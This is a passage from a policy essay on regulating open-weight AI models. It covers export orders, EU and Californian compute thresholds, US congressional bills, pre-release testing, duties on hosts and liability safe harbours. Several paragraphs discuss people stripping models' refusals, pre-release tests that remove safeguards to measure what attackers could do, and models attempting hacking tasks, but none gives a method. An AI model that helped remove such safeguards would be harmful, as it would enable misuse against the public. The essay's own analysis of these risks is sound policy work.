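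Whatever its legal merits, the order stopped both models everywhere, because they ran on servers Anthropic controlled. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. If researchers had found something alarming in that model a week later, Z.ai could have deleted its download page, but every copy already downloaded would have kept working.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, present Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 as a response to the directive, as they do new models from Rio de Janeiro's city government and the Japanese company Sakana. Training a leading model takes much longer than a day, so the directive can have affected only the timing and advertising of GLM-5.2. But they are right about the incentive, because a foreign business that has lost a hosted model overnight has good reason to want one that nobody can take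 away. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".

The department could try sending a similar letter to an American developer that is about to publish weights. Weights that anyone can download will reach foreigners, so a licence requirement would amount to a ban on publishing them. But American export rules generally don't cover published technology. The developer could argue that the weights left the department's control as soon as they were public, a question no court has decided.

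In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled exports of the most advanced models' weights but exempted weights that developers had published. The Trump administration decided not to enforce it.

### Current rules

The main rules in Europe and the United States measure a model by the number of calculations its developer used to train it. The table shows whether publishing the weights changes the developer's duties.

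| Rule | Models covered | Effect of publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general duties | General-purpose models | Exempts the developer from some documentation, if the licence is open enough |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Presumed to apply above 10²⁵ calculations | No exemption |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ calculations | No exemption |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Advanced models whose developers volunteer them | American open-weight models reportedly exempt |

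The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they built them, for regulators and for companies that build on the models. Developers are exempt from this requirement if they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's design and use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training data.

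This exemption doesn't apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", a category for the most capable ones. Their developers must assess the risks, test the models adversarially and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but a recall wouldn't remove copies on private computers.

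People who remove a model's refusals will rarely be subject to any of these duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally counts as its developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Removing refusals uses a tiny fraction of that.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Developers above the threshold must publish a report before they release a new model, and must tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. The law doesn't let California block a release. A similar law in New York takes effect in 2027, and Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Illinois legislators passed one in May 2026.

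These thresholds may miss some capable open-weight models. By a common estimate, training takes about six calculations per token for each weight that the model uses on it. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, uses about 55 billion weights per token, so the number of training tokens it would need to cross California's threshold is roughly:

10²⁶ / (6 × 55 × 10⁹) ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴

Ergo would need 300 trillion tokens of training data to reach SB 53's threshold and about 30 trillion to reach the EU's, which is ten times lower. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models in 2025 on about 36 trillion. If Amazon used a similar amount, the EU's strictest duties would apply to Ergo, but none of SB 53's would. This estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which would add to Ergo's total training compute.

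The executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary 30-day cybersecurity review of models before their release. The framework that followed in August reportedly exempts American open-weight models. This seems backwards for safety, because the government can ask a company to withdraw a hosted model after release but can do very little about published weights. The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy, since many American politicians want their country's open-weight models to compete with Chinese ones. In September, a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

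### The proposals in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft covered much more than powerful models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it would have restricted state AI laws for three years. In July, the two representatives introduced the part on the most advanced models as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

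The bill's duties apply when a developer "deploys" a model, which includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights clearly qualifies. The developer must publish its assessments of catastrophic risk by the time it releases the model. If a company first hosts a model and publishes the weights later, it may need to make a new assessment and publish another report. The bill requires large developers to explain how they secure their "nonpublic" weights, so its drafters evidently expected that some weights would be public.

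Larger companies have more duties. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must have an independent audit every year. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether it controls catastrophic risk well enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

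The June draft had instead covered large developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue, Roll Call (2026) reported. A company that gives its models away may earn little from them, so a high revenue threshold could miss a developer that spends billions on open-weight models. The new test would cover more of these companies but still leave out universities and small non-profits.

The bill also affects how developers may argue about marginal risk. When they assess catastrophic risk, they can leave out information available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model, but not merely because a rival's model already provides it. This fixed baseline would make it harder for many small increases in risk to add up unnoticed. But the bill counts help with weapons only if it is "not publicly available", and a developer might argue that help from a model anyone can download is publicly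 available.

Another provision could give developers a reason to drop licence terms that forbid removing a model's refusals. It requires a developer to report unauthorised modification of a covered model's weights within 72 hours of learning about it. Removing refusals is authorised, and so needs no report, if the licence lets users change the model freely, but if the licence forbids it, the developer might have to report every altered copy it hears about.

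It is also unclear whether a person who removes refusals would count as a developer. The threshold of 10²⁶ calculations covers both the original training and later changes, so a hobbyist who alters a large enough model and posts it online might have to publish a report, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. A court could decide that only whoever did the original training is a developer. The bill requires officials to define which modifications are substantial, but that may not settle who is responsible for them.

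*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a draft bill in September from Reuters reporting, as the Senate negotiators had not published any text. The draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

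The Senate draft would apply to the most advanced models, which Reuters identified as those of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. If "most advanced" means the best models at any given time, the law would not cover open-weight models as long as they lag behind. A threshold set at a fixed level of ability would cover them once they reached it.

In the House, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a bill that would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and provide for civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". States could adopt stricter rules. The sponsors were still seeking advice on the bill's wording.

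### What critics say the bills would do

Bolt (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Push Has a Second Target*, published on the conservative site Townhall, argues that the large AI companies want federal regulation partly because it would limit competition from open-source models. The provisions of the FRONTIER Act described above don't single out open weights, and a company that has spent a billion dollars on AI can afford an audit. Complying with the bill would still take time and money, for developers of hosted models as well as open ones.

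Critics argue more persuasively that the outside assessments could burden open models more than hosted ones, even under a rule that treats all models alike. An assessor might accept refusals and classifiers as adequate protection for a hosted model, but a user can remove both from a downloaded one. The same assessor could therefore approve the hosted version and object to publishing the weights.

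This wouldn't necessarily be unfair, since published weights do lose these protections and the bill directs assessors to weigh the expected benefits of publication against catastrophic risk. The outcome would depend on how much assessors valued independent research, privacy and competition, which are hard to compare with a small chance of a disaster.

### Mandatory testing before release

Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a US bill that would keep advanced AI systems off the market until the government approved them as meeting safety criteria. The Department of Energy would examine each model's training data and weights as well as its behaviour. The department already employs people who know nuclear secrets, so it could check for dangers that private companies can't.

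Anthropic also supports letting the government block releases. In June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed mandatory testing modelled on the approval of new medicines, which Graylin and Rosenwasser call a reversal of the company's earlier position. When the export directive arrived a few days later, Anthropic said the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments", but through a transparent process set out in law, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

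The company's own draft bill, which leaked in October, was narrower than this suggests. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) says the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. After the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

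The word "imminent" is a particular problem for open weights. A company can leave a dangerous hosted model online until the threat is close and still switch it off in time. With published weights, the harm may come a year later, after somebody has altered the model and learned how to use it. That harm may not look imminent at release, and by the time it does, an order to the developer is useless. The emergency power in the SAFE AI Act may have the same weakness, depending on how the act defines immediate danger.

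A test before publication would also have to measure what an attacker could do with the model. Testers would need to remove the refusals and train the model further, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because a test with the refusals in place only shows how the model behaves for people who don't alter it. The result would still go out of date as people build better software around the model after its release, so a regulator would need to leave some margin for these improvements.

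Testing can't stop people from copying a model that has passed, so it is useful only if it comes before publication. A law that allowed publication while the results were pending would defeat the purpose of testing.

A more serious objection is that foreign models would remain available. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most capable open-weight models are Chinese. By Raschka's figures for December 2026, the best American open-weight model was about 12 weeks behind the best Chinese one. If a regulator had blocked the American model, an attacker could still have downloaded the better Chinese one.

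American testing would matter more if an American company were about to publish a model well ahead of every open-weight rival. The delay would then last until a foreign developer caught up, which might be long enough to fix the most urgent software flaws.

Graylin and Rosenwasser write that China already requires every public AI service to pass a security assessment and register before launch, and that more than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025. They take this as evidence that regulation needn't stop a fast-moving industry. It is weaker evidence that such a review would make open weights safer, because GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both came from Chinese companies, and neither model's safeguards kept it from attempting the hacking tasks that testers gave it.

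The loss to research depends on the threshold. By the same estimate as before, each model in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment on filtered training data took about 2.3 × 10²² calculations to train, more than 4,000 times below the American threshold. A law aimed at the largest models would not affect experiments like this. But safety researchers also want to examine leading models directly, and they could not if a regulator blocked publication. The government could reduce the loss by giving approved researchers access to the weights under secure conditions, although this would exclude many people who now need no permission.

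### Duties on hosts and providers

The law could instead leave publication alone and regulate the websites that distribute weights and the companies that run models for customers. It could require the websites to remove models built for crime, or to respond when an authority identifies a dangerous file. It could require the companies to install classifiers, keep records or check who their customers are.

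The businesses that offer published models on their servers are far fewer than the users, and many are in the United States. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* says that any company with servers can offer a published model, as Amazon and Microsoft do. An American law could therefore cover much of American customers' use of Chinese models, even though it couldn't reach the developers.

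Legal duties on providers would matter most for the most capable models, because few people can run those at home. The duties would not cover people who run small models on laptops or skilled users who rent chips to run large ones.

Websites that host models can do only so much, because many unrestricted models have already spread from one site to others. Foreign services that advertise keeping no logs would probably accept the customers that American companies turned away.

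China's rules on generative AI hold the company offering the service responsible for what the model produces, and the government can fine, suspend or blacklist it, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Such a broad duty encourages providers to refuse too often, since they risk punishment for answering but lose little by declining. A narrower duty could require providers to act only on clear signs of serious crime.

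A law can also single out models made for one harmful purpose. The British government's Crime and Policing Bill of 2025, for example, set out an offence of making, possessing or distributing AI tools optimised for producing sexual abuse images of children. Such an offence gives a website a fairly clear reason to remove these models. The approach is harder to apply to an ordinary language model without refusals, because the same model will help a novelist, a security researcher or a fraudster.

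These rules would hinder research less than a ban on publication would, but they would still make it harder to study how models lose their refusals, which requires altered copies. A website could keep these copies available to verified researchers instead of deleting them.

### A safe harbour for open developers

A legal safe harbour protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. For open-weight models, it might protect a developer who tested a model properly before release from being sued over what a stranger later did with an altered copy. Uncertainty about liability probably discourages a university or small company more than it discourages Amazon, which has many lawyers.

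Whether a liability shield made anyone safer would depend on its conditions. An unconditional shield would remove one of the few financial reasons developers have to filter training data or test for misuse. The law could instead shield only developers who filter out the most dangerous biology, test a version of the model without refusals and publish the results. Someone could still copy and alter the model, but it would contain less information about dangerous biology.

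American AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security threats, including the theft of their models. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it if they promise to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. Businesses that now rely on Chinese models would have an American alternative and could plan around future releases.

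The institute bases its case partly on independent tests that found Chinese models easier to manipulate than American ones. This difference matters to a bank worried about a criminal hijacking its AI agent, but much less for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can strip the refusals from an American model too. Hedlin wants the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority, but these would reduce deliberate misuse only if they were safer because dangerous information had been left out of them and attackers had no equally capable alternative.

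This proposal would help research more than the other main proposals because it would lead to more published models. It also wouldn't depend on foreign governments. But a fixed schedule could pressure companies and evaluators to approve a model that wasn't ready, and a mistake would be permanent.

### No special restriction, and the concentration of power

The remaining position is that the law should punish fraud, attacks and abuse but not restrict publication. Its supporters can point out that much dangerous information is already public and that many serious crimes require more than information. They can also say that restrictions mainly burden people who obey them, since an attacker will download whatever is available.

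Opponents of restriction also argue that if only a few companies may run the best models, those companies decide what everyone else can ask, and a government that controls the companies gains the same influence. Fable 5's users saw how this could work in June, when a single letter cut them off regardless of what they were doing. Restriction would also protect the large companies from cheaper rivals. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter is a service for switching between models, so its customers aren't typical, but they evidently value the choice.

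Open weights only partly reduce this concentration. Training a leading model still takes a very large company, and running one takes expensive hardware. Whoever has the most chips can run the most copies, so a government or rich company may gain more from a release than a student with a laptop.

A company that publishes a powerful model also exercises power, because it makes a permanent decision for everyone, including people who will bear the risk and had no say. A public regulator with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal could be more accountable than a company acting alone or an official sending a secret letter. This would partly address the objection to concentrated power, but the regulator might still favour established companies or a political ally.

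The case against restricting release is strongest when a new model adds little to what people can already download. It is much weaker for the first open-weight model with a seriously dangerous ability, because people can't already download a model with that ability, and prosecuting the first attacker would come too late for the victims. Regulators would have to identify that model before its release, while its developer still held the only copy.
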